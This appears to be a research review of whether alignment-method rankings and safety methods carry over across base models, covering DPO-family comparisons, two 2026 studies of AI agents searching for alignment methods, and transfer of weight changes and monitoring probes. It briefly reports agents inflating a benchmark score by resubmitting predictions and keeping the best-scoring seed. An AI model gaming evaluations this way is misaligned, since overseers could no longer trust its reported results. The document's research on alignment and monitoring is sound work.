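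The rankings almost completely reversed between the two versions of Llama-3-8B because most methods improved the Base version's average, but almost none improved the Instruct version's. RRHF lowered the Base average by 0.2 points and raised the Instruct average by 0.1, so it ranked last on Base and first on Instruct, where training generally did harm. The two set-ups also used different preference data, so the model was not the only difference between them.

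On Mistral-7B Instruct, all nine methods scored below the model they started from, so the top-ranked method is the one that lowered the score least. Only 1.6 points separate the best method from the worst, and the scores have no error bars, so much of the disagreement between the two Instruct models could be noise. ORPO's win on Mistral-7B Base is clearer, but most of its lead comes from IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. ORPO scored 28.4 on it, and no other method scored above 12.9.

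Changing the benchmark could disrupt the ranking of methods more than changing the model family. Replacing Mistral with Llama could produce much the same winners on AlpacaEval 2. But the correlation between the AlpacaEval 2 ranking and the six-test ranking was only −0.02 on Mistral-7B Base and 0.31 on Llama-3-8B Base.

Differences between broad types of method seem to hold across models better than differences between individual methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods on three models, trying at least 24 combinations of settings for each. Four were pairwise methods, such as DPO and SimPO, which train on the gap between the two responses in a pair. The other four were pointwise methods, which raise or lower the probability of each response separately.

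On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The pairwise methods also led on Arena-Hard on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring between 19.0% and 21.5%, while the pointwise ones scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. The order within the pairwise group changed between these two models. ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B, while IPO and SimPO each led on one benchmark on Mistral 7B. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the pairwise and pointwise groups were hard to tell apart.

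Gorbatovski's team suggests that pairwise and pointwise methods perform differently only when a task is moderately hard for the model. Pointwise methods keep adjusting pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity that could go to harder pairs. When the task is easy, the model has capacity to spare, and when it is very hard, neither type of method helps much. If this is right, the advantage of pairwise methods on UltraFeedback could fade as models improve. The team supports this explanation with toy experiments and an analysis of real data, but its main comparisons include no model released after 2024.

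The same team also gave Llama 3.1 8B different amounts of SFT, from about 2,000 conversations to 208,000, before applying each method. With more than 5% of the data, pairwise methods generally did better than pointwise ones. With 3%, the pointwise method ASFT beat SimPO and ORPO, though not DPO or IPO. A ranking can therefore depend on how much SFT the same base model has received.

### KTO and PPO on early models

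Signs that rankings depend on the model appeared well before these comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Without prior SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on the smallest and largest. The two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia.

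They concluded that the advantage appears only above a minimum model capacity. Parameter count alone can't explain this, since KTO had a clear advantage on the 7-billion-parameter Llama but not on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Age doesn't explain it either, because both families came out in early 2023. A more likely cause is that the Llama models had trained on at least three times as much text. The evidence that the families differ is also weaker than it looks. A significant result on one and a non-significant result on the other don't show that the two results differ, and the team did not report a direct test of the difference.

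The same paper also compared DPO with a simplified form of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. The simplified version gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did much worse. A study that stopped at 13 billion parameters would have found the two methods equally good.

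Later results for KTO and DPO depend on the test as well as the model. When Ethayarajh's team used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, which is based on Mistral-7B, KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K. In Meng's very similar Mistral-7B Base set-up, KTO lost to DPO by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. Li found KTO 2 points ahead of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but 4 points behind on the 7-billion-parameter one. Ethayarajh's team argued that no single loss is best everywhere.

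PPO usually trains on responses that the model writes during training, so it depends on the starting model more directly than DPO does with a fixed dataset. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that PPO outperformed DPO on Llama 2, but Lambert, a co-author, reported in his newsletter Interconnects in 2024 that early attempts on other base models had not gone as well. He gave no scores for those attempts, and poor settings or software could have been to blame. His remark is a reason to repeat the comparison on newer models, but it is not evidence that DPO would outperform PPO on them.

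### The same size in a different generation

To isolate the effect of age, a team would need to apply several methods to models of about the same size from successive generations of one family, tuning each method separately on each model. None of the comparisons above does this. Li's models differ in size but not generation. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were released seven months apart, but they come from different developers.

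In one experiment, *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) comes closest to testing whether method rankings hold across models. It used Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which share an architecture, came out three months apart, and both come in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes. It subtracted the weights of the Llama 3 base model from those of Llama 3 Instruct, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. Without further training, the resulting models were about as good as Llama 3 Instruct and sometimes better. The larger one reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score.

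Meta's post-training changes therefore still worked on a slightly newer base model. But the experiment transferred only one finished recipe, so it could not show whether two methods would rank the same on both models. The models were also an easy case for transfer, because the same developer released them three months apart.

In Gorbatovski's results, pairwise methods beat pointwise ones on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which came out ten months apart. This is some indirect evidence that large differences between methods can hold across models released at somewhat different times. It is only weak evidence about a 2026 model, which may have been through several stages of training that neither of these base models received.

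Researchers still publish rankings based on one old model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compares PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on factual accuracy, safety and three other qualities. It finds DPO and KTO the most accurate and PPO and DPO the safest, and offers these findings as guidance for choosing a method. All the models tested started from LLaMA-7B, which was more than two and a half years old when the paper came out. The paper covers more qualities than most, but the results above give little reason to expect the same rankings on a different base model.

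### How much the choice of method matters

An unstable ranking does little harm if the choice of algorithm makes little difference. Lambert took roughly this view in 2024, writing that variants of an algorithm usually differ less than popular datasets do. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DPO on an older preference dataset added 1.3 points to the average score. Switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO added 1.2. The paper covers a wide range of datasets and tests, so the result does not rest on a single benchmark.

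Gorbatovski's team also found that many reported advantages disappear with careful tuning. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When the team first gave the model a separate round of SFT and then used only ORPO's preference term, the score rose to 24.1%, so how they ran ORPO mattered more than whether they used ORPO or DPO.

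Li also ranks the choices by their effect on GSM8K. Model size changes the score by about 50 points, the type of training by about 10, generating new responses during training by about 9, and the loss function by only about 1. These figures are not quite comparable, because most of the 50 points is a difference in starting scores. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model was already 45 points ahead of the 1.5-billion one. The figure for loss functions also conflicts with Li's own results, in which SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO on the smaller model and 5.6 points better than KTO on the larger.

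Other benchmarks show larger effects. In the AlpacaEval 2 results from Meng and colleagues, the nine methods raised Mistral-7B Base's score by 1.4 to 13.1 points with the same preference data. The starting model sometimes mattered more than the method. Before preference training, Llama-3-8B Instruct scored 19.8 points higher than the Base version's SFT checkpoint, while the best and worst methods on the Base version were 11.2 points apart.

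The effect of the starting model also has to be separated from its effect on the ranking. A benchmark score can be divided into four parts:

S(m,b) = overall average + effect of backbone b + effect of method m + interaction of m and b

A better base model raises every method's score, and if the gains are equal, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if some methods gain more than others, and these differences can be large even when two methods have similar average scores. In Li's experiments, SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and lost by 7.4 at 7 billion. Averaged over the two sizes, the methods differ by only about 1 point, but choosing the better method raised the score by at least 5 points at either size.

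## Tests that carried methods to newer or larger models

In two studies from 2026, researchers working with Anthropic developed alignment methods on small open models, then tried them on larger ones. A method from the first study made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. In the second, methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. Both studies mainly tested the effect of size, because few of the larger models were much newer than the small ones.

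### A method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4

The April 2026 study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

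PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher judges 60% of cases correctly and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

The main task was to decide which of two chat responses was better. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, from February 2024, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, from April 2025. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was much more capable, the teacher still did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

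Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, or 800 hours in total, inventing and testing their own methods. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000. That score is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored best.

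The team then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, even though the model was the same. It relied heavily on the judgements the student made before training, which were much weaker for code.

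The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and the company's own data about which chat responses are more helpful. The best configuration raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues do not give the scores needed to convert this figure into a PGR.

### Why the method may have failed

The method that Wen's team describes treats the teacher's labels as noisy measurements. The untrained student first chooses between responses A and B, under several wordings and in both orders. The method records the student's margin m, which is log p(A) − log p(B), averaged over these versions. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong in cases of that kind. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. In simplified form:

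odds that A is better = e^m × P(teacher picks A | A is better) / P(teacher picks A | B is better)

The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and its new predictions help correct the labels again. The method consists of two rounds of this kind of alternation, which statisticians call expectation maximisation (EM).

Suppose the teacher picks A, and is right 70% of the time whichever response is better. If the student clearly prefers B, with m = −2, the probability that A is better falls from 70% to 24%, and the method reverses the label. If the student slightly prefers B, with m = −0.2, the probability falls only to 66%, and the method keeps the label. When margins are that small, the method does little more than train the student on the teacher's labels.

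Wen and colleagues found that the margins on Anthropic's data were too weak to correct the labels much. They suspect this was because they elicited the model's preferences poorly, rather than because the idea cannot work on a large model. They asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the failure on coding, where a method also depended on weak judgements from the untrained student. But the team did not test it by trying a better way of asking.

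Age is unlikely to be the cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, one month after Qwen 3. Anthropic doesn't publish Sonnet 4's size, but the model almost certainly has far more than 4 billion parameters.

A team that searches on small models and carries over only the best methods can also discard methods that would work on large ones. The agents' attempts to use reinforcement learning, or to teach the student through examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models. Wen and colleagues think more capable models might benefit from these approaches.

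### Which method the team tried

Anthropic's two accounts of the study differ on which method the team tried on Sonnet 4. In the announcement, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, which would be the one with a PGR of 0.97. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as the EM method, which they list at 0.78, below another method at 0.93. The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* follows the announcement in calling it the "winning method".

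The technical post is more specific, so it is probably more reliable. The announcement also uses "most effective method" for the one that carried over to mathematics and coding, so its readers would conclude that a single method passed those two tests and then failed on Sonnet 4. But Anthropic says it evaluated only one idea on Sonnet 4, so if the technical post is right, the team never tried the 0.97 method there.

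### Methods for ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test in August 2026. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of headroom a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve.

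For each failure, the team chose a starting model from five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It considered only models with starting scores between 0.05 and 0.9, and took the one with the most room to improve. It set the lower limit because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked a necessary ability. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 separately scored examples.

After the search, the team picked one of the leading methods for each failure and ran it on a larger model. For each failure, the table shows the pair of models and the share of headroom that the winning method closed on the small model. Chen and colleagues label the larger models in their chart only by family and size, so the versions and dates given here are the most likely ones.

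| Failure | Headroom closed | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen3.5-2B (early 2026) | Qwen3.5-4B (early 2026) | 2 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma-2-2B (July 2024) | Gemma-2-9B (June 2024) | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen3.5-2B (early 2026) | Qwen3.5-4B (early 2026) | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi-4-mini (February 2025) | Olmo-3-7B (November 2025) | 1.8 |
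| Social bias | 60% | Olmo-3-7B (November 2025) | Phi-4 14B (December 2024) | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi-4-mini (February 2025) | Phi-4 14B (December 2024) | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama-3.2-3B (September 2024) | Phi-4 14B (December 2024) | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama-3.2-3B (September 2024) | Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo-3-7B (November 2025) | Phi-4 14B (December 2024) | 2 |
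| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen3.5-2B (early 2026) | Qwen3.5-4B (early 2026) | 2 |

In all ten cases, the larger model did better after training than before on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model generates difficult conversations and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in each. The larger models were about as safe after training as before, or safer.

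Four of the ten methods also worked in a different model family, which is a harder test than moving to a larger model from the same developer. But the larger model was clearly newer than the smaller one only for jailbreaks (by about nine months) and power seeking (by about three). In five cases it was slightly or much older. Phi-4 was 20 months old when the study appeared, and Gemma-2-9B was 26. None of the larger models had more than about 14 billion parameters.

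Chen and colleagues compared each trained model only with the same model before training, so the results do not show whether the methods would still beat DPO or any other rival on the larger models.

The methods may have carried over partly because most of them generate new training data each time they are run. Of all the methods the agents proposed, 74% used responses written by the model being trained. The winning method for deception, for example, asked Gemma-2-2B neutral questions, recorded its answers, and then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt offered a tip for a different one. When this method is run on a larger model, the examples come from that model's own answers, so the data doesn't become outdated the way old datasets such as UltraFeedback do.

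### The cost in instruction following

As a side effect, all ten methods lowered the small models' scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Scores fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points with the methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. The method for reward hacking also lowered scores on GSM8K by 10 points.

The team had a rule to reject methods that damaged general ability, but it only caught large falls. A method failed the check if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 IFEval prompts, this allowed falls of up to about 11 to 13 points. Each fall could therefore be noise when taken alone. If rises and falls were equally likely, though, ten falls out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand times. (The true odds are somewhat better than that, because methods tested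 on the same model share a starting score.)

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) write in another version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualification missing from parts of the first version. A developer who applied one of these methods to a current model would need to measure the loss of capability again. The loss could be smaller because the model follows instructions more reliably, or larger because the model has more capability to lose.

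### Searching against several benchmarks

Chen's team also tested what happens when agents optimise for a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the resulting method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and did harm on a third, where the figure was −11.9%. In three larger searches on jailbreaks, each against a different benchmark, every team improved its own benchmark score, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero.

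These tests all used the same small models, so they tested the methods on new benchmarks but not on new models. They still help explain the difference between the two Anthropic studies. The August agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers then used another benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The April agents optimised for one chat dataset, so their methods could more easily depend on something peculiar to it.

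Methods that score higher in the search also don't reliably carry over better. For deception, the August team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower Petri scores mean safer behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, but the last two scores do not differ significantly. Similarly, the 0.97 method from April might not have done any better on Sonnet 4 than the 0.78 one.

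### The Claude Opus 4.8 experiment

Another experiment in the August study used a much newer and more capable model, and readers could easily mistake it for a transfer test. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's Petri score and a perfect one. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full training, closed 72%.

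The agent ran a new search on Opus 4.8 instead of applying a method that had worked on Gemma or Qwen. It measured each attempt on Opus 4.8 and kept the best, so the winning method only had to work on the model used to select it. The 65% may also be partly due to luck, because it was the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit that guided the search.

To limit the resources needed for the search on Opus 4.8, the team let the agent change only the training data, not the training method. This rule would have excluded some of the earlier winners. For example, the best method against sycophancy on Qwen3.5-2B trained the model to match a version of itself whose internal activations the method had pushed away from sycophancy. That closed 26.4% of the headroom. When the team restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with any data they liked, the best result was 4.5%.

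The team ran similar searches on two larger open models, with twelve agents working on each for a week. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In these searches too, the team selected methods on the same model it reported results for. Anthropic presents the Opus 4.8 result as an early sign that a weaker model could help align its successor. If so, developers may sometimes prefer to search again on each new model instead of relying on methods found on older ones, although they would have to repeat the runs.

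### Moving weight changes between versions

Researchers can also apply a method's output, such as changed weights or a trained detector, to a new model without running the method again. Neither success nor failure shows whether the method itself would work on that model.

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure as ParamΔ, adding the weight changes from Llama 3 8B's instruction training to the Llama 3.1 8B base model with no further training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

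| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | With Llama 3's weight changes | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

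The old weight changes made the newer base model follow instructions, and it beat Llama 3.1 Instruct on two of the six benchmarks. But it mostly reproduced the results of the old training, scoring within 1.3 points of Llama 3 Instruct on five of the six. On MATH it scored about 20 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct, so keeping the old training meant missing most of the improvement from Meta's newer recipe.

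Changes made to an older model can also be unnecessary in a newer one. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct on three languages and transferred the changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, this raised the newer model's score by 15.5 points in Turkish and 4.7 in Malagasy, but lowered it from 33.0 to 32.3 in Sinhala. Even before the transfer, Llama 3.1 Instruct did better in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct, which scored 29.0.

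A second experiment clearly separates a training method from the weight changes it produces. Lin and colleagues trained five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from pre-training, and 4 and 5 from mid-training. They then took the weight changes from training one checkpoint and added them to another. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Checkpoint | Before training | After its own training | With changes from checkpoint 1 | With changes from checkpoint 3 | With changes from checkpoint 5 |
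|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 45.1 | – | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 60.4 | 32.0 | – | 24.0 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 27.5 | 68.6 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 75.5 | 19.6 | 70.3 | – |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved every checkpoint, but the resulting weight changes often did not carry over to other checkpoints. Adding checkpoint 1's weight changes to checkpoint 5 cut its accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%, whereas training checkpoint 5 directly on the same data raised it to 75.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that weight changes carry over best between models close together in weight space. Transferring them requires the same architecture and size, so the technique can't move training to a larger model or to most other model families.

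The column for direct training also shows how one method performed on successive stages of the same model, which is rarely tested. The gain was 36 points on checkpoint 3 and about 11 on checkpoint 4, which had been through part of mid-training. Checkpoint 4 had less room to improve, but direct training also achieved a smaller share of the possible gain, 32% compared with 48%. Mid-training had probably taught the model some of what the fine-tuning data contained, which matches what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they compared older and newer base models.

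### Moving probes between models

A linear probe is a simple detector that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. A developer might use one to flag harmful prompts before the model answers. Weights fitted to one model don't work directly on another, because the two models represent information differently. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe.

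The tests covered all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The oldest, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024, and the newest from 2026. The table gives the median AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Probe trained on the target model | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
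| hh-rlhf (safety of prompts) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MATH-500 (difficulty of problems) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false statements) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

On the first three tests, transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. The sycophancy test was harder because an example counted as positive if the target model changed its answer to agree with the user, and different models do this on different prompts. A more flexible type of probe lost even more on this test, falling from 0.82 to 0.62.

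The probe that performs best on its original model does not always transfer best. On TruthfulQA, a small simplification in how Alpman and Altun fitted the probe lowered its AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it slightly after transfer, from 0.81 to 0.82. The simpler fit ignores details that help on one model but don't recur on others.

These results concern monitoring, which only reads a model's activations. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun also tried to change a model's behaviour by writing translated activations or weights back into it, but these attempts failed the criteria they had set in advance. An alignment method has to change behaviour, so the probes' success is weak evidence that such methods will carry over.

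### Forecasting a new model's behaviour

Alignment forecasting tries to predict how one model will behave from the behaviour of others. It doesn't change the new model, but a good forecast could show whether the fault a method fixes is likely to persist. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict the failures of each generation from what developers knew about the one before, including its training set-up and capabilities. They suggest this for failures too new or rare to have benchmarks, but they did not build or test the forecaster.

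Alpman and Altun measured how well pairs of models agreed on which prompts led them to give in to the user. Agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so one model's sycophancy on a particular prompt was a poor guide to another's. The overall rate of sycophancy could still be easier to predict, since two models can give in equally often on different prompts.

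### What changed in each test

The tests differ in what changed between the original model and the new one. "Data" here means the source of the training examples or labels.

| Test | Size | Family | Data | Training system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April methods on mathematics and coding | Same | Same | Changed | Same | One method worked on both, the other only on mathematics |
| April method on Claude Sonnet 4 | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | +0.5 points, within noise |
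| August methods, six failures | Changed | Same | Same recipe | Same | Gains held |
| August methods, four failures | Changed | Changed | Same recipe | Same | Gains held |
| Weight changes, Llama 3 to 3.1 | Same | Same | No new training | No new training | Close to the older Instruct model |
| Probes between six models | Mostly changed | Mostly changed | Same labels, except for sycophancy | Same | Little loss on properties of the prompt, more on sycophancy |

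The August methods still worked on larger models and different model families, so neither change necessarily makes a method fail. But the tests covered only moderate increases in size, from a few billion parameters to at most 14 billion. The step from Qwen3-4B to Claude Sonnet 4 was probably much larger, and could cause problems that would not show up in the August tests.

The data is the more likely cause. One of the April methods failed on coding when only the data had changed, and the team attributes the Sonnet 4 failure to the model's preferences on Anthropic's comparisons being too weak. But the team changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. Running the EM method on Qwen3-4B with Anthropic's comparisons would show whether the data alone could cause the failure. To find out whether the method can work on the larger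 model, the team could run it on Sonnet 4 with the original chat dataset.

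## How authors can test transfer

Each of those two follow-up experiments would change one part of the failed test and keep the rest fixed. A team with a new method can plan its tests the same way from the start by choosing backbones that differ in known ways. Testing on a handful of backbones still leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether the method will work on another, and a short calculation can quantify that uncertainty.

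### Stating which models the claim covers

Which base models a team should test depends on what it wants to claim. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) offers a useful format for claims about a single model. A recipe specifies the base model, the training data, the training procedure and its settings, the software, and the sources of randomness that vary between runs. The scope of a claim includes the recipe, the evaluation data, a score and the minimum acceptable value of that score. The claim is that a new run of the recipe has at most some small probability of scoring below the minimum.

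To support a claim about an alignment method, researchers have to test the method on multiple base models from a stated population. For example, a team might claim that its method beats well-tuned DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters released since late 2025. Results on Mistral-7B, which is older, would be useful for comparison with earlier papers but would not be evidence for this claim.

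A team can limit its claim to a narrower population of models if it states the limit. For example, a team with a method for strengthening weak refusals could limit its claim to models that refuse fewer than half of harmful requests. It should then report how many current models it checked and how many qualified, because the method matters less if hardly any current model has weak refusals.

The team should write down the population and the list of backbones before it sees any results. Otherwise it can drop a backbone on which the method fails and redefine the population to fit the rest.

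### Choosing the backbones

Four backbones are enough to separate the main differences. The table uses real models as examples.

| Backbone | Example | Compare with | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one earlier papers used | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Published scores | None, if the team has copied the set-up correctly |
| Current, same family, similar size | Qwen3.5-9B | The older backbone | Generation |
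| Current, different family, similar size | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B | Family |
| Current, same family, larger | A larger Qwen 3.5 model | Qwen3.5-9B | Size |

The team can also use the older base model to check its code. If its DPO run on that model scores far from the published result, the team should find out why before interpreting results from newer models.

These comparisons isolate single factors less well than they appear to in the table. A new generation differs from the last in data, training recipe and release date, so the second row cannot show which of these matters. Model sizes also change between generations, as they did in the Gemma models that Mitra tested.

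The backbones should have reached the same stage of training, because this can matter as much as anything in the table. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, rescored many published reasoning models with the same software and hardware. One reinforcement learning method, Oat-Zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5%. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on the outputs of its R1 model, and this distilled version scored 84.9% before any reinforcement learning. Of nine later models that added reinforcement learning to the distilled version, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the benchmarks. Different groups trained these models in different ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a method developed on a base model may add little once the model has been through another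 stage of training.

### Tuning every method equally

The team should try the same number of settings for the new method and for each older method, on every backbone. Otherwise, extra tuning can make a method look better than it is. Suppose scores vary by 1.5 points from run to run, and the team tries 20 equally good settings of a new method. The best run will score about 2.8 points above the settings' true average. If the team runs DPO only once, the new method will seem to win by about that much even if the two are equally good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own comparison with human researchers, because each of their winning methods was the best of roughly 150.

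To avoid the bias, the team can choose settings on separate validation prompts, retrain with new random seeds, and report only the retrained models' scores on the test prompts.

Some teams will want to tune on the older base model and keep those settings on every model. This tests whether someone can use the published settings without further work, which is worth knowing, but a failure could mean only that the settings need adjusting. If a method fails with the old settings and works after retuning, the team should report both results.

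The settings for generating answers need tuning too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, scores moved by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens, moved scores by up to 8 points. The team recommends choosing the best values for each model and using them for every benchmark. The untrained backbone needs the same care, including a prompt format that suits it.

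If a method trains on responses generated by the backbone, each new backbone has to generate its own, because reusing the old responses would train the new model on another model's output. With a fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback, the team can keep the data the same for the main comparison, then repeat one run per method with responses from the new backbone to see whether outdated data reduced the method's gain.

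Readers also need each base model's score before training and after any shared SFT stage. Without these scores, they cannot tell whether a model gained less because it had less room to improve.

### Seeds, machines and software

Chance affects a score at two stages, when the model trains and when it generates answers to the test. Hochlehnert's team studied the second by testing nine finished models 20 times each. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points.

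Variation between runs is enough to reverse rankings. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6, and its starting model averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8. If the scores are roughly normal, a single run of each would put the starting model ahead about 15% of the time. Open-RS1 and Open-RS2 had closer averages, 28.9% and 31.3%, and a single run of each would give the wrong order about 40% of the time. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model.

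They recommend at least ten test runs on small benchmarks. Averaging ten runs cuts the chance of ranking DeepScaleR and its starting model in the wrong order to less than 0.1%. Even with ten runs, 30 problems are not a good sample of mathematics, so a larger benchmark is better where one exists.

The machine and the software can affect a score as much as the method does. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters. Two evaluation programs both gave DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model 26.6%, but one gave another model, S1.1-7B, 22.2% and the other gave it 17.7%. The choice of program doubled the gap between the two models. A team that tests its old base model on one cluster and its new one on another could mistake a difference between the clusters for a failure to transfer.

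Repeating the test does not capture the randomness in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training with one recipe several times, using new seeds to set the order of the data and the initial values of the LoRA weights. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions, so an error bar that covers only the questions would be too short by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3.

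Authors can also check that the seed has an effect. Comparing the final losses of two runs with different seeds takes a minute, and identical results are a warning. The fault in Li's software came from a PyTorch component, DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 unless the training code passes it another. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. After the fix, the three runs scored between 48.22% and 49.58%.

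### More backbones or more seeds

With a limited number of runs, adding base models usually helps more than adding seeds for each one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct data on this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pre-training datasets, they used three 1-billion-parameter base models that differed only in their pre-training seed. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, then measured how often the resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests.

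For one dataset, the standard error of the average failure rate is

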